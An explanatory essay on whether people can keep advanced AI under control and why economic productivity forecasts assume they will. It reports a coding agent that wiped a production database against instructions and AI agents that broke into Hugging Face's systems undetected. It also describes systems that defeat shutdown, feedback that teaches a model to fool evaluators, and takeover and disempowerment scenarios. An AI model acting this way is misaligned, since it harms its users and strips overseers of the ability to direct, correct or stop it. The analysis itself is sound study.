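# Can humans keep advanced AI under control, and why do productivity forecasts assume they will?

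## What control over AI means and what a productivity forecast measures

Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much more an economy will produce once firms use it widely. They treat AI much like a better engine or a cheaper computer, which a firm buys and puts to work. They can forecast a gain of several percent in a country's gross domestic product (GDP) without addressing whether the AI will follow instructions. That omission wouldn't matter for most machines, but computer scientists, companies and governments disagree about whether people can keep more capable AI systems under control. Some of the doubters helped invent the methods companies now use to train these systems.

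### Directing, correcting and stopping

People control an AI system when they can direct it, correct it and stop it. Directing a system means giving it a task and having it do that task rather than another. Correcting it means changing its behaviour after finding a fault, through new instructions, further training or narrower permissions. Stopping it means ending what it is doing and preventing it from resuming. Official documents use similar wording. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), uses the phrase "direct, modify, or shut down". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025, uses "direct, constrain or stop" in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

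These powers have to work even when the system would otherwise do something else. A hitchhiker does not control the car just because the driver is already going to his town. Similarly, a long record of obedience leaves it uncertain whether a system would still obey if an instruction conflicted with its own tendencies. This uncertainty matters most for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An agent can delete a file or send a payment itself, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

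The most widely used definition of loss of control comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce. The term covers only scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The report's glossary has a slightly different phrase, "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues, working from the 2025 edition, complained that "no clear path" left it unclear whether the definition includes cases where recovery is possible but ruinous. The newer wording, "extremely costly", does include them.

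Bengio and colleagues distinguish loss of control from everyday cases in which a system produces something its developer or user did not want. They add that for control to be lost, a system must have the capabilities to undermine it, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity to do so.

### Control and alignment

Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at and what people want from it. It is easy to confuse with control because the owners of a well-aligned system rarely have reason to test whether they could stop it. Words such as "aim" and "resist" describe behaviour here and do not imply that the system is conscious.

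An AI system can be aligned with what people want without being under their control. Suppose a system runs a region's electricity grid, reduces outages and bills, and works towards what the residents want. Over the years, engineers have removed the manual switches, and the software restores itself from copies whenever somebody turns off a server. Nobody minds until an error turns up in how the system predicts demand, or the residents vote to close a power station that it keeps running. They then find that they have no way to change the system and that nobody has controlled it for years.

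The opposite case, misalignment without loss of control, has occurred in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was misaligned because it had learned the wrong goal, but the researchers still had complete control because they could end the run, change the training and start again.

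Alignment cannot replace control. Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment, AI systems would still malfunction occasionally, and people would need a way to interrupt them. An AI system also has to be aligned with someone's intentions. Bengio and colleagues say these could be the intentions of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole, and a system that follows its developer's wishes may well go against its user's.

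Control can come from corrigibility and from supervision. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown without resisting, and whether anyone can reliably build one is a separate technical question. Supervision means that people, or tools they trust, check what an AI system does and step in when needed. The strictest form is the "human in the loop", where a person reviews and approves each action before the system carries it out. Corrigibility and supervision can each partly make up for a lack of the other. A firm can use an incorrigible system with enough restrictions and monitoring, and it can leave a corrigible one unsupervised for longer.

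Supervision can also become less reliable even while people keep checking a system's answers. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, human feedback made a system better at convincing evaluators that its answers were right, without making the answers right more often.

### Degrees of control

In real cases, control is rarely kept or lost completely. Ignored instructions are at the mild end. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped an entire production database, the live data a business runs on, after its users had told it to change nothing. The users briefly could not direct the system, but they could still stop it. This may already be a loss of control under the European code's wording, since the users could not reliably direct the model, but it is not one under the Safety Report's, since regaining control was simple.

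A much more serious case is the break-in of July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side only on the 19th. It quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying, "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening." *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* ("Will AI run out of control and destroy humanity?"), an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, applied the Safety Report's definition to the same event and reached the opposite conclusion. It argued that one intrusion by a research model poses a different degree of danger from a system that can hold resources for a long time and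 keep people from intervening.

Much of this disagreement is about how serious a failure must be before the term applies. Under the Safety Report's definition, the July break-in was a serious failure of control that people stopped. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sets a lower bar. Its definition covers only whether humans can reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and does not mention whether they can regain control. The Panel also warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people will stop the next one, as agents become more capable and better at hiding what they do.

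The most extreme loss of control is AI takeover, in which AI systems make the most important decisions and people cannot reverse them. People disagree about how close the July break-in came to that, and no one has a way to measure it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks it was close. According to the summary of his lectures in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully.

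Stix and colleagues tried to measure the scale of loss of control. They read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They used that damage as a stand-in for both severity (how many people are harmed, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They call a scenario a "deviation" if the damage is below about $1.4 billion, an American government threshold for an event of national importance, adjusted for inflation. "Bounded" loss of control is above that threshold, but people can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction.

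Four of the 12 priced scenarios ended in extinction. Their costs ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none fell in the lowest band, where the wiped database belongs. Because one dollar figure served for both axes, the chart does not distinguish an expensive but brief disaster from a cheap but permanent one. This is a weakness because permanence is what separates a loss of control, in the Safety Report's sense, from a costly accident.

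Loss of control can also be gradual. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a range from a system rapidly copying itself out of its developer's reach to a gradual disempowerment of people. Bengio and colleagues call the slow kind passive. Society relies on AI for so many decisions that people gradually lose control, even though no system ever evades them. A bank might let AI approve its loans, then set its prices, then choose its staff, and find after ten years that it employs nobody who could do these jobs. It could still switch the AI off, but not without serious harm to its business. Each of those steps may well have looked like progress in the economic statistics.

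### Who holds control

The Safety Report's phrase "outside of *anyone's* control" sets a low bar for control. By this standard, a system is under control if a single firm or ruler can direct, correct and stop it, whatever everyone else thinks of its behaviour.

A shopkeeper who rents an AI accounting service can direct it within limits set by the vendor. The company that trained the underlying model can change or withdraw it overnight, and a government with jurisdiction over that company can order it to do either. "Humans remain in control" is true of both the shopkeeper, who may have very little control, and the company, which may have nearly all of it.

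Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, thinks the question of "who controls those who control the AI" is neglected. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, he suggests that AI-enabled oligarchy or tyranny may not be much better than a catastrophe caused by the machines. He also explores an extreme case, which he regards as a tail risk, in which GDP could shrink dramatically even though no AI system escapes its owners' control. Forecasters who assume that AI will be obedient therefore still have to decide whom it will obey.

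The people in control can also choose to delegate decisions to AI. AI companies disagree about how much decision-making authority people should eventually delegate, and rivals have criticised Anthropic's position, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. People still control a decision they have delegated as long as somebody can take it back.

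### What the forecasts count

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. A bakery adds to it what customers pay for the bread, minus what the bakery pays other firms for flour and electricity.

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. If the bakery makes 1,000 loaves a day with 40 hours of work, its labour productivity is 25 loaves an hour. The owner then buys another oven, which raises her stock of equipment by a quarter, and the same 40 hours yield 1,100 loaves. Labour productivity rises 10 percent, to 27.5 loaves an hour, though nobody has found a better way to bake.

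Total factor productivity (TFP) corrects for this. It is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and it is economists' usual measure of what technology contributes to growth. They weight each input by its share of costs. If equipment makes up 40 percent of the bakery's combined spending on labour and equipment, then 25 percent more equipment accounts for about 10 percent more bread (0.4 × 25), and TFP has hardly changed. If the owner had instead reached 1,100 loaves with the old ovens and the same hours, by planning the day better, the whole 10 percent would have been TFP growth.

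To work out what AI will add, many economists use a task-based model. It treats output as the result of many tasks, each done by people or by machines, whichever is cheaper. The bakery's tasks include mixing, shaping, baking, serving, ordering flour and keeping the accounts. Suppose that ordering and accounts make up 10 percent of its costs and that an AI agent does them for 30 percent less. Total costs fall by 3 percent, and TFP rises by about as much:

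gain in TFP ≈ share of costs in the affected tasks × saving on those tasks

Adding up calculations like this across the whole economy produces a national forecast. Baking is a bottleneck task because the oven limits the bakery's output no matter how fast the orders go out.

Productivity forecasts therefore depend heavily on how many tasks AI can take over. Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement among economists to differing views on whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. AI that could do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people is called transformative AI, and models that include it can produce extreme results. Carvalho cites a model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones in which AI automates the production of both ideas and goods, and income per person becomes infinite in finite time.

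The bakery's 30 percent saving assumes that the agent orders the flour the owner wants. If she checks every order, and her time comes to 20 percent of what the tasks used to cost, the saving shrinks to 10 percent and the gain in TFP to 1 percent. The model can therefore include supervision as a cost, if the forecaster remembers to enter it. But it can't represent an agent that keeps ordering flour after the owner has cancelled, because it records only who does each task and at what price.

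A productivity forecast can be read as a conditional estimate of how much output will rise if AI does certain tasks at a certain cost. On this reading, the forecaster makes no claim about how likely AI is to do those tasks at that cost. To weigh the gain against a chance of disaster, economists use a separate welfare calculation, which includes a coefficient for risk aversion (how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain helps).

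Opinions differ on whether the condition will hold. Some economists think a forecaster can reasonably leave the question of control aside, while others expect ordinary institutions to maintain control. Some AI researchers believe good design can secure control, and others believe sufficiently capable systems will escape it however they are designed. Still others think humans will lose control even if no system escapes, because competition will lead firms and states to give it away.

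## How productivity forecasts assume that control is kept

Economists can apply the bakery's formula to a whole country. Hulten's theorem (1978) justifies this when the cost savings are small and the economy is efficient, so that prices reflect every cost. If an AI agent damages a stranger's computers while doing its task, no price includes that cost, so the formula leaves it out.

### One formula, two answers

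Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the formula to test claims that AI will have large effects on the economy, and got a small number. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists his four inputs. He assumes that 20 percent of GDP comes from tasks exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or greatly speed them up. Firms find AI worth using on 23 percent of those tasks, so it affects 4.6 percent of the economy (0.20 × 0.23). Where they use it, labour costs fall by 27 percent. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of exposed tasks, so the total cost of an affected task falls by 14.4 percent (0.27 × 0.535). The gain in TFP is then

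0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66 percent over ten years, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

According to Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024), the 27 percent is Acemoglu's average of two studies of people working with AI assistants, which found gains of 14 percent for customer-service employees and 40 percent for analysts. In the customer-service study, an AI tool suggested chat replies but employees still answered the customers, so the measured gain already accounts for the time they spent reading suggestions and rejecting bad ones. An estimate built on such studies implicitly includes human supervision. It may not apply to agents that send replies themselves, which could save more but also do more damage when they make a mistake.

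Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and get a gain ten times as large. They raise the exposed share of GDP from 20 to 60 percent, following a study that looked at the abilities a job requires instead of its list of tasks. They raise the share of those tasks on which AI pays from 23 to 50 percent, because they expect computing to keep getting cheaper by about 22 percent a year. They also add a study of programmers, who worked 56 percent faster with AI, and this lifts the average saving to 40 percent. With labour's share at 57 percent, the gain in TFP is

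0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

or 6.8 percent over ten years, about 0.68 points a year. If they take the lowest published value for every input they get 0.07 points a year, and if they take the highest they get 1.24. As a check, they also compare AI with earlier technologies. A wave like electricity in Europe in the 1920s would add 1.3 points a year to productivity growth, and one like American computing in the late 1990s would add 0.8.

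Control enters the formula through the share of tasks on which AI is worth using. The formula assumes that firms don't use AI where it would cost more than it saves, so every task in that share adds to output. This holds only if firms notice when the AI is costing them money and can stop it. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be too low because AI could also speed up research, or too high because a few large firms dominate the supply of data and computing power. They don't raise the possibility that a firm could adopt AI and then fail to direct it.

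### Where the Anthropic Institute's model puts AI

The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic, published a more detailed model in September 2026 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use it to trace how AI could change the American economy up to 2030. They call their results scenarios, not predictions, and attach no probabilities to them.

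The smallest unit in the model is one performance of a task, such as one review of a contract. Its output is

output = A × α_L × ℓ + α_K × k

where ℓ is the amount of labour and k the amount of capital that go into it. The two α terms measure how productive labour and capital are at this particular task. A is the economy's stock of ideas, which makes workers more productive at everything. AI counts as capital, along with lorries and photocopiers. The plus sign means that labour and capital are interchangeable within a task, so a contract review by a lawyer and one by a machine count as the same thing.

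Firms then give each task to whichever is cheaper:

cost = the smaller of w / (A × α_L) and r / α_K

Suppose a firm pays a lawyer $100 for a review, and AI becomes productive enough to do one for $64. The firm gives the review to the AI. If the rental price of capital then rose so much that the AI's review cost more than the lawyer's, the firm would give the work back to the lawyer.

Korinek and colleagues assume control in the term α_K × k. A firm that rents k units of capital, each with productivity α_K, gets α_K × k units of the task it ordered. The equation has no variable for an AI system's goals, so in the model the system cannot refuse the task, do a different one, or continue after the firm stops paying for it. Wages and rents add up to total output, and the rents go to the owners of capital, so an AI system has no output to divert to its own purposes.

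Korinek and colleagues note that a firm could in principle stop using AI for a task and hand it back to a worker. In their model, the firm would do so only if the rental price rose, relative to the wage, by more than the AI's original cost advantage. Price is the only reason to switch back, and the machine never prevents it. Workers in the model also don't get worse at tasks they have stopped doing, so it could not produce a gradual loss of control like the bank's.

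In this framework, Korinek and colleagues distinguish automation, where AI does a task outright, from augmentation, where a worker does it with AI's help. The distinction matters a great deal for wages and for how much capital firms need, but it doesn't affect the gain in TFP, which depends only on how far the cost of the task falls. If the cost of a legal review falls by a third, TFP rises by the same amount whether a lawyer checks every review or nobody does.

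### The three scenarios

Their formula for TFP has the same four parts as Acemoglu's, with slightly different definitions, so the inputs can go side by side.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those on which firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
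| Saving where they use it | 27% | 40% | 0.30 log points | 0.45 log points | 0.80 log points |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% by 2030 | 3.1% by 2030 | 13.4% by 2030 |

A saving of 0.45 log points lowers the cost of a task by about 36 percent. In the substantial scenario, multiplying the four inputs gives 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032. The exact solution is slightly lower because multiplying only approximates it when changes are large.

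GDP rises by more than TFP because cheaper production attracts investment. GDP ends 1.6 percent above its path without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the substantial one and 32 percent in the extreme one. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger by 2030, which accounts for more than half of the extra GDP.

In the model, investors supply this capital in response only to the rate of return. Korinek and colleagues don't consider whether investors trust the machines, but they do test a weaker response to returns. If capital responds a third as strongly as they assume, the extra GDP in the extreme scenario drops from 32 to 21 percent. A scare about control that made investors cautious might have a similar effect, on top of any direct damage.

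The extreme scenario depends most on humans keeping control of AI. By 2030, AI takes part in 30 percent of the work that people were paid to do in 2024, and it does nine-tenths of that share, or 27 percent of all paid work, with no worker involved. The economy grows by 15.4 percent a year, while nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers (those in management, professional, sales and office jobs) are unemployed. Korinek and colleagues do not model AI that speeds up its own development separately, but treat any gains from it as part of the saving per task that they assume at the outset.

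They openly list what they leave out, beginning with "catastrophic risks, political economy considerations, business cycles, and possible financial market disruptions". They add that any of these could be important in any of the scenarios, including the modest one. "Catastrophic risks" covers the worst losses of control, but not the wiped database or an agent that needs constant watching. Costs like those would have to be subtracted from the saving per task, as the bakery owner's checking was.

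The three scenarios roughly span the published forecasts. Korinek and colleagues put the modest scenario near Acemoglu's estimate and early figures from economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They match the substantial one to forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023, such as Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. For the extreme one, they draw on research into transformative AI, including GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI.

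These groupings are loose. The OECD economists have since raised their forecast. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project gains for 65 American industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Korinek and colleagues place the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, alongside Goldman Sachs. But in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report that it projects a GDP gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, which is closer to the modest scenario.

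Small and large productivity forecasts can make the same assumption about control. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent and the extreme scenario's 32 percent both assume that AI does the task the firm gives it. They differ in how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much each use saves.

### Four ways to treat control

A forecaster can leave out control of AI without saying so, list it among the things the model omits, state it as a condition of the forecast, or include failures of control as something that slows growth.

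Aghion and Bunel leave out the risk of losing control without comment, as forecasters normally do for a new technology. Readers therefore can't tell whether the forecasters judged the risk to be negligible or never considered it. Korinek and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by stating that their model omits catastrophic risks, but readers still can't tell how much including them would change the results.

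A forecaster can also discuss harm from AI without discussing control. Acemoglu considers AI tasks with negative social value, which can raise measured output while making people worse off. If a firm uses AI to manipulate its customers, the harm comes from the firm's aims, even if it has perfect control of the system.

Forecasters could state in one sentence that their figures hold if people can direct, correct and stop the AI. The arithmetic would stay the same, but a finance ministry would know that it also needs an estimate of how likely people are to keep that control before it plans a budget around the forecast.

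### Alignment as a brake on growth

Treating the control problem as a limit on growth is harder, because the forecaster has to decide how much output it would hold back. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) attempt this in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They ask whether AI could raise the growth of world output to 30 percent a year, about ten times the usual rate in rich countries, and consider nine objections, including that AI may be too hard to align.

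Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a firm has no interest in using an AI system on a large scale if it cannot get the system to do a job safely, however impressive it looks in the laboratory. Some systems would be usable only with a person checking them. Language models that invent references, for example, would need checking wherever facts matter. People might also deliberately build AI to be less independent than a human employee, for fear of what it would do otherwise. Humans would then have to keep making the key decisions, which could slow down everything else.

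In each case, some tasks stay with people. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore treat misalignment as a limit on the share of tasks that AI can take over, which turns it into an ordinary bottleneck. They already have a formula for bottlenecks. Suppose that people must still do a fraction f of all tasks, and that AI supplies practically unlimited work on the rest. People move over to the tasks that remain, and total output rises by a factor of

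(1 / f)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily the economy can make do with more of one task and less of another. A low σ means that tasks depend heavily on one another, as baking and serving do in the bakery.

If people keep 10 percent of tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold, and annual growth would exceed 30 percent unless the change took much longer than a decade. If AI is so hard to align that people keep 25 percent of tasks, and σ is only one-third, output rises eightfold. An economy growing at 30 percent a year grows eightfold in about eight years, so a slower transition would stay below the 30 percent threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that alignment problems could block explosive growth under those conditions.

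They regard both numbers as pessimistic, though they concede that alignment problems make the 25 percent more believable. They think alignment difficulties are "unlikely" to block explosive growth. They also warn against multiplying this estimate with their estimates for other objections as if they were independent, because several of them depend on the same uncertain σ. Overall, they put the odds of explosive growth by the end of the century at about even.

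This approach has an advantage over not mentioning control, because it gives people who care only about output a reason to care about alignment. Firms miss out on savings from every task they are afraid to hand over to AI. The approach also describes cautious buyers well. For example, a hospital that doesn't trust an AI system to prescribe drugs keeps its doctors and gives up the savings.

But firms can avoid an unsafe system only if they know in advance that it is unsafe. A system that performs well in trials and fails later will still be adopted. Even OpenAI, which knew its own agents far better than an ordinary customer would, was late to notice the July break-in.

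In this calculation, misalignment can at worst leave people doing their old jobs, so output never falls below what it would have been without AI. The formula has no negative term for the damage from a misaligned system that destroys something or that people can't turn off. Economists who want to estimate the cost of a catastrophe have had to build separate models.

### What economists expected when asked

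A survey can capture what a formula leaves out, because respondents can consider anything. Karger and colleagues, who include researchers from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, asked five groups how AI would affect the American economy. According to the Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the respondents included 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. They answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, before the July break-in.

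Respondents first forecast growth and other measures for 2030 and 2050, taking everything they believed into account. They then made the same forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030 and said how likely each was. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive.

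Karger and colleagues came close to stating control as a condition. They told respondents that a capability counted only if AI could do the task "as inexpensively and as reliably as humans today". They added that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely firms used it, since regulation, social norms or technical trouble might delay its use. But reliability is only part of control. The software that ran the electricity grid in the previous section's example was reliable for years, yet nobody could switch it off. A forecast for the rapid scenario is conditional on AI doing its job well, but not on people still being able to stop it.

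The median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. Typical forecasts from government agencies and private firms are 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. The economists took the technology seriously, giving on average a 47 percent chance to the moderate scenario and 14 percent to the rapid one. Their median growth forecast for the rapid scenario was still only 3.5 percent a year, and the figure across the expert groups was around 4 percent.

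If it grew 3.5 percent a year, the American economy would produce $54.7 trillion in 2050, compared with $43.7 trillion at 2.5 percent. The economists also expected the rapid scenario to cut the share of adults in the labour force to 55 percent by 2050. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, expects 62.2 percent. Both growth rates are far below the 15.4 percent in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, and further still below the 30 percent that Erdil and Besiroglu consider possible.

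Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. Any belief respondents had about control would show up in their views on those economic effects. Most of the economists' reasons for expecting moderate growth were familiar, such as slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of chips and electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that "some economists" raised the possibility of extreme outcomes, including existential risks from AI, social collapse and war, but it gives no count. Some respondents who expected the fastest growth predicted that in a radically changed world the United States might no longer exist.

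The Anthropic Institute surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and fed their answers into its model. The survey questions covered when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. Respondents who expected AI to be capable but disobedient had no way to indicate that they expected it to disobey. The median result, a GDP 8.6 percent higher by 2030, was close to the substantial scenario.

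The Chicago Fed survey let respondents count disasters, but a median forecast is a poor way to detect them. Suppose an economist believes there is a 5 percent chance that AI wrecks the economy by 2050, and otherwise expects growth of around 2.5 percent. Including the disaster moves her median only to about the 47th percentile of her ordinary forecast, so she would still report close to 2.5 percent. Her average would fall by much more. The ranges that respondents gave can also miss disasters. For the rapid scenario, the economists' 80 percent range for growth in 2050 ran from 1.0 to 7.0 percent a year. If the remaining 20 percent is split evenly between the two ends, an economist could give that range while believing that the chance of collapse was almost one in ten.

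## Reasons for leaving loss of control out of a forecast

Some forecasters mention that they have left out loss of control. Korinek and colleagues, for example, list catastrophic risks among their omissions. But few forecasters defend the choice at length. The fullest defence is in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND. Sytsma wanted to know how much growth a country would forgo if it used AI only as a tool and never let it work by itself. He assumed for this purpose that people had solved alignment and control.

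### Tools and agents

Sytsma compares two imaginary futures. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive, especially researchers looking for new ideas, but it always works under human supervision. In Agent World, AI agents do the work and the research themselves, and they can eventually help increase their own numbers. Both futures start from the same economy in 2025 and run to 2045.

Output in Agent World is

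output = K^α × [A × (H + ω × N)]^(1 − α)

where K is the stock of capital, A the stock of ideas, H the number of human workers and N the number of agents. One agent does the work of ω people, and α is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.35. In Tool World N is zero, so the workforce grows only as fast as the population, by 0.5 to 0.7 percent a year. In Agent World a country can enlarge its workforce by buying computers, because

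N = χ × stock of computing hardware

where χ is the number of agents that one unit of hardware can run. Agents also work as researchers, which adds to A. From a year that Sytsma places somewhere between 2026 and 2030, they can begin to replicate, and χ then rises as computing gets cheaper.

Nobody knows the right values for most of the model's inputs, so Sytsma gives them ranges. χ varies by a factor of a thousand, and one agent does the ordinary work of one to ten people and the research of one to 20. He ran the model 1,000 times with values picked at random from these ranges.

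| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

By 2045, Agent World's GDP is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's. A few runs with very large economies account for much of that gap. If the two economies grew steadily at their mean rates of 2.0 and 5.8 percent, they would differ only by a factor of about two after 20 years. In roughly 2 percent of the runs, Tool World grows faster because the agents are inefficient and there is too little hardware to run them on. In runs where agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers, Agent World is growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045.

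### Why Sytsma assumes control

Sytsma writes, "I assume that AI agents work reliably for human ends." The simplest of his three reasons is that the assumption provides a baseline. A government considering restrictions on agents needs to know how much output it would give up, which is whatever reliable agents would have produced. Similarly, a warehouse owner needs to know what the goods are worth before deciding how much to spend on fire doors.

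He also argues that the case for Tool World is stronger if people can't reliably align agents. Leaving out failure therefore biases the comparison in favour of agents. If tools still look like a reasonable choice in that comparison, adding the risks would make them look even better.

Finally, he treats growth and alignment as separate questions. An economist can work out what an obedient agent would produce without knowing how to build one. Computer scientists can study obedience separately, and policymakers can combine the answers.

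### The price of doing without agents

Sytsma uses his baseline to work out how large the benefits of safety would have to be to justify giving up agents. He adds up each future's output from 2025 to 2045, discounting later years at 8 percent a year. He then calculates what percentage he would have to add to Tool World's total for a planner to find the two futures equally good.

How much more output a planner would want from Tool World in return for forgoing agents depends on the planner's risk aversion. A planner with little risk aversion (a coefficient of 0.5) would want 23 percent more, and one with a great deal (a coefficient of 10) would want 10 percent more. Tool World's discounted output is roughly 12 times 2025 GDP, so these percentages equal 2.8 and 1.2 times 2025 GDP. Forgoing agents would be worthwhile if staying in Tool World brought safety benefits of that size in total over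 the 20 years.

These figures look small next to an economy 3.6 times larger. Most of the extra output arrives late, so discounting shrinks it, and a risk-averse planner gives little weight to the few runs with gigantic economies. Sytsma calls the threshold "relatively modest" and says that preventing human extinction could plausibly be worth an infinite amount. His assumption of perfect control favours agents as much as possible, yet it produces a result that a cautious government could use.

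The threshold depends on when the calculation stops. If Agent World keeps growing faster after 2045, the benefits of safety would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times a year's GDP. Sytsma also calculates that making agents able to replicate one year sooner is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP, or about 5 percent for each month. He warns that this leaves out any harm that rushing would do to safety.

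The planner's risk aversion doesn't apply to loss of control either, because the agents do as people wish in all 1,000 runs. The planner is uncertain only about how much richer the agents will make everyone.

The argument that failed alignment would favour Tool World also holds only if people learn of the failure in time. Sytsma's planner chooses once, at the start. A country that chooses agents and discovers in 2040 that they no longer obey may have no way back to tools. Sytsma cites Acemoglu and Lensman, who find that it can be best to adopt a risky technology gradually and learn about the danger along the way. But in his own model, growth is only marginally faster than in Tool World when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers. A country that stopped there to see whether its agents were safe would give up nearly all of the gain while it waited.

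### Missing data

Other economists leave out loss of control because they see little evidence from which to estimate it. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr (2025) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas drew several possible paths for American GDP per person up to 2050. On one path, machines smarter than people end scarcity, and GDP shoots upwards. On another, they cause human extinction, and GDP falls to zero. Wynne and Derr set both aside because there is "little empirical evidence" for giving either much weight. They prefer a path on which AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade.

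They at least apply the same standard to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, but Sytsma does not. He calls the agents' ability to replicate "pure speculation", yet he gives it a range of values and runs the model with them. He could also have guessed a range for the chance that agents turn against their owners. He left it out because he had decided to measure only the benefits, not because he lacked data.

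Wynne and Derr wrote in June 2025, a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. Forecasters now have more incidents to study, but they can't tell from incidents that people stopped how often people would fail to stop one. A permanent, worldwide loss of control could happen only once, so forecasters will never have past cases to count, and an economist who insists on having them will leave the risk out however large it is.

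Economists also have professional reasons to avoid the subject. The journalist John Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, called it rare for a central bank to model the economics of human extinction. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained that neither of the Dallas Fed's extreme lines rested on a model, a regression or "even a spreadsheet". *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers entering the field, suggests that work on existential catastrophe may be hard to publish because economists like to study trade-offs and such a catastrophe leaves nothing to trade off. These pressures help to explain why so few forecasts include loss of control, but they have no bearing on how likely it is.

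### Modest AI and cautious firms

Forecasters who expect little from AI have a better reason to leave out loss of control. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate rests on studies of AI assistants, and a tool that only suggests replies to a customer-service employee has very little opportunity to escape control. If AI remains this limited for ten years, the omission hardly affects the forecast.

But a productivity forecast covers the AI that firms use, while the danger may come from AI they haven't started using. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A forecaster could be right that AI will add less than 1 percent to total factor productivity in a decade because most firms are slow to adopt it, but we couldn't infer from this what the most advanced systems were doing inside the companies that build them. A short horizon doesn't justify Sytsma leaving out loss of control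 either, since agents in his model may start to replicate as early as 2026.

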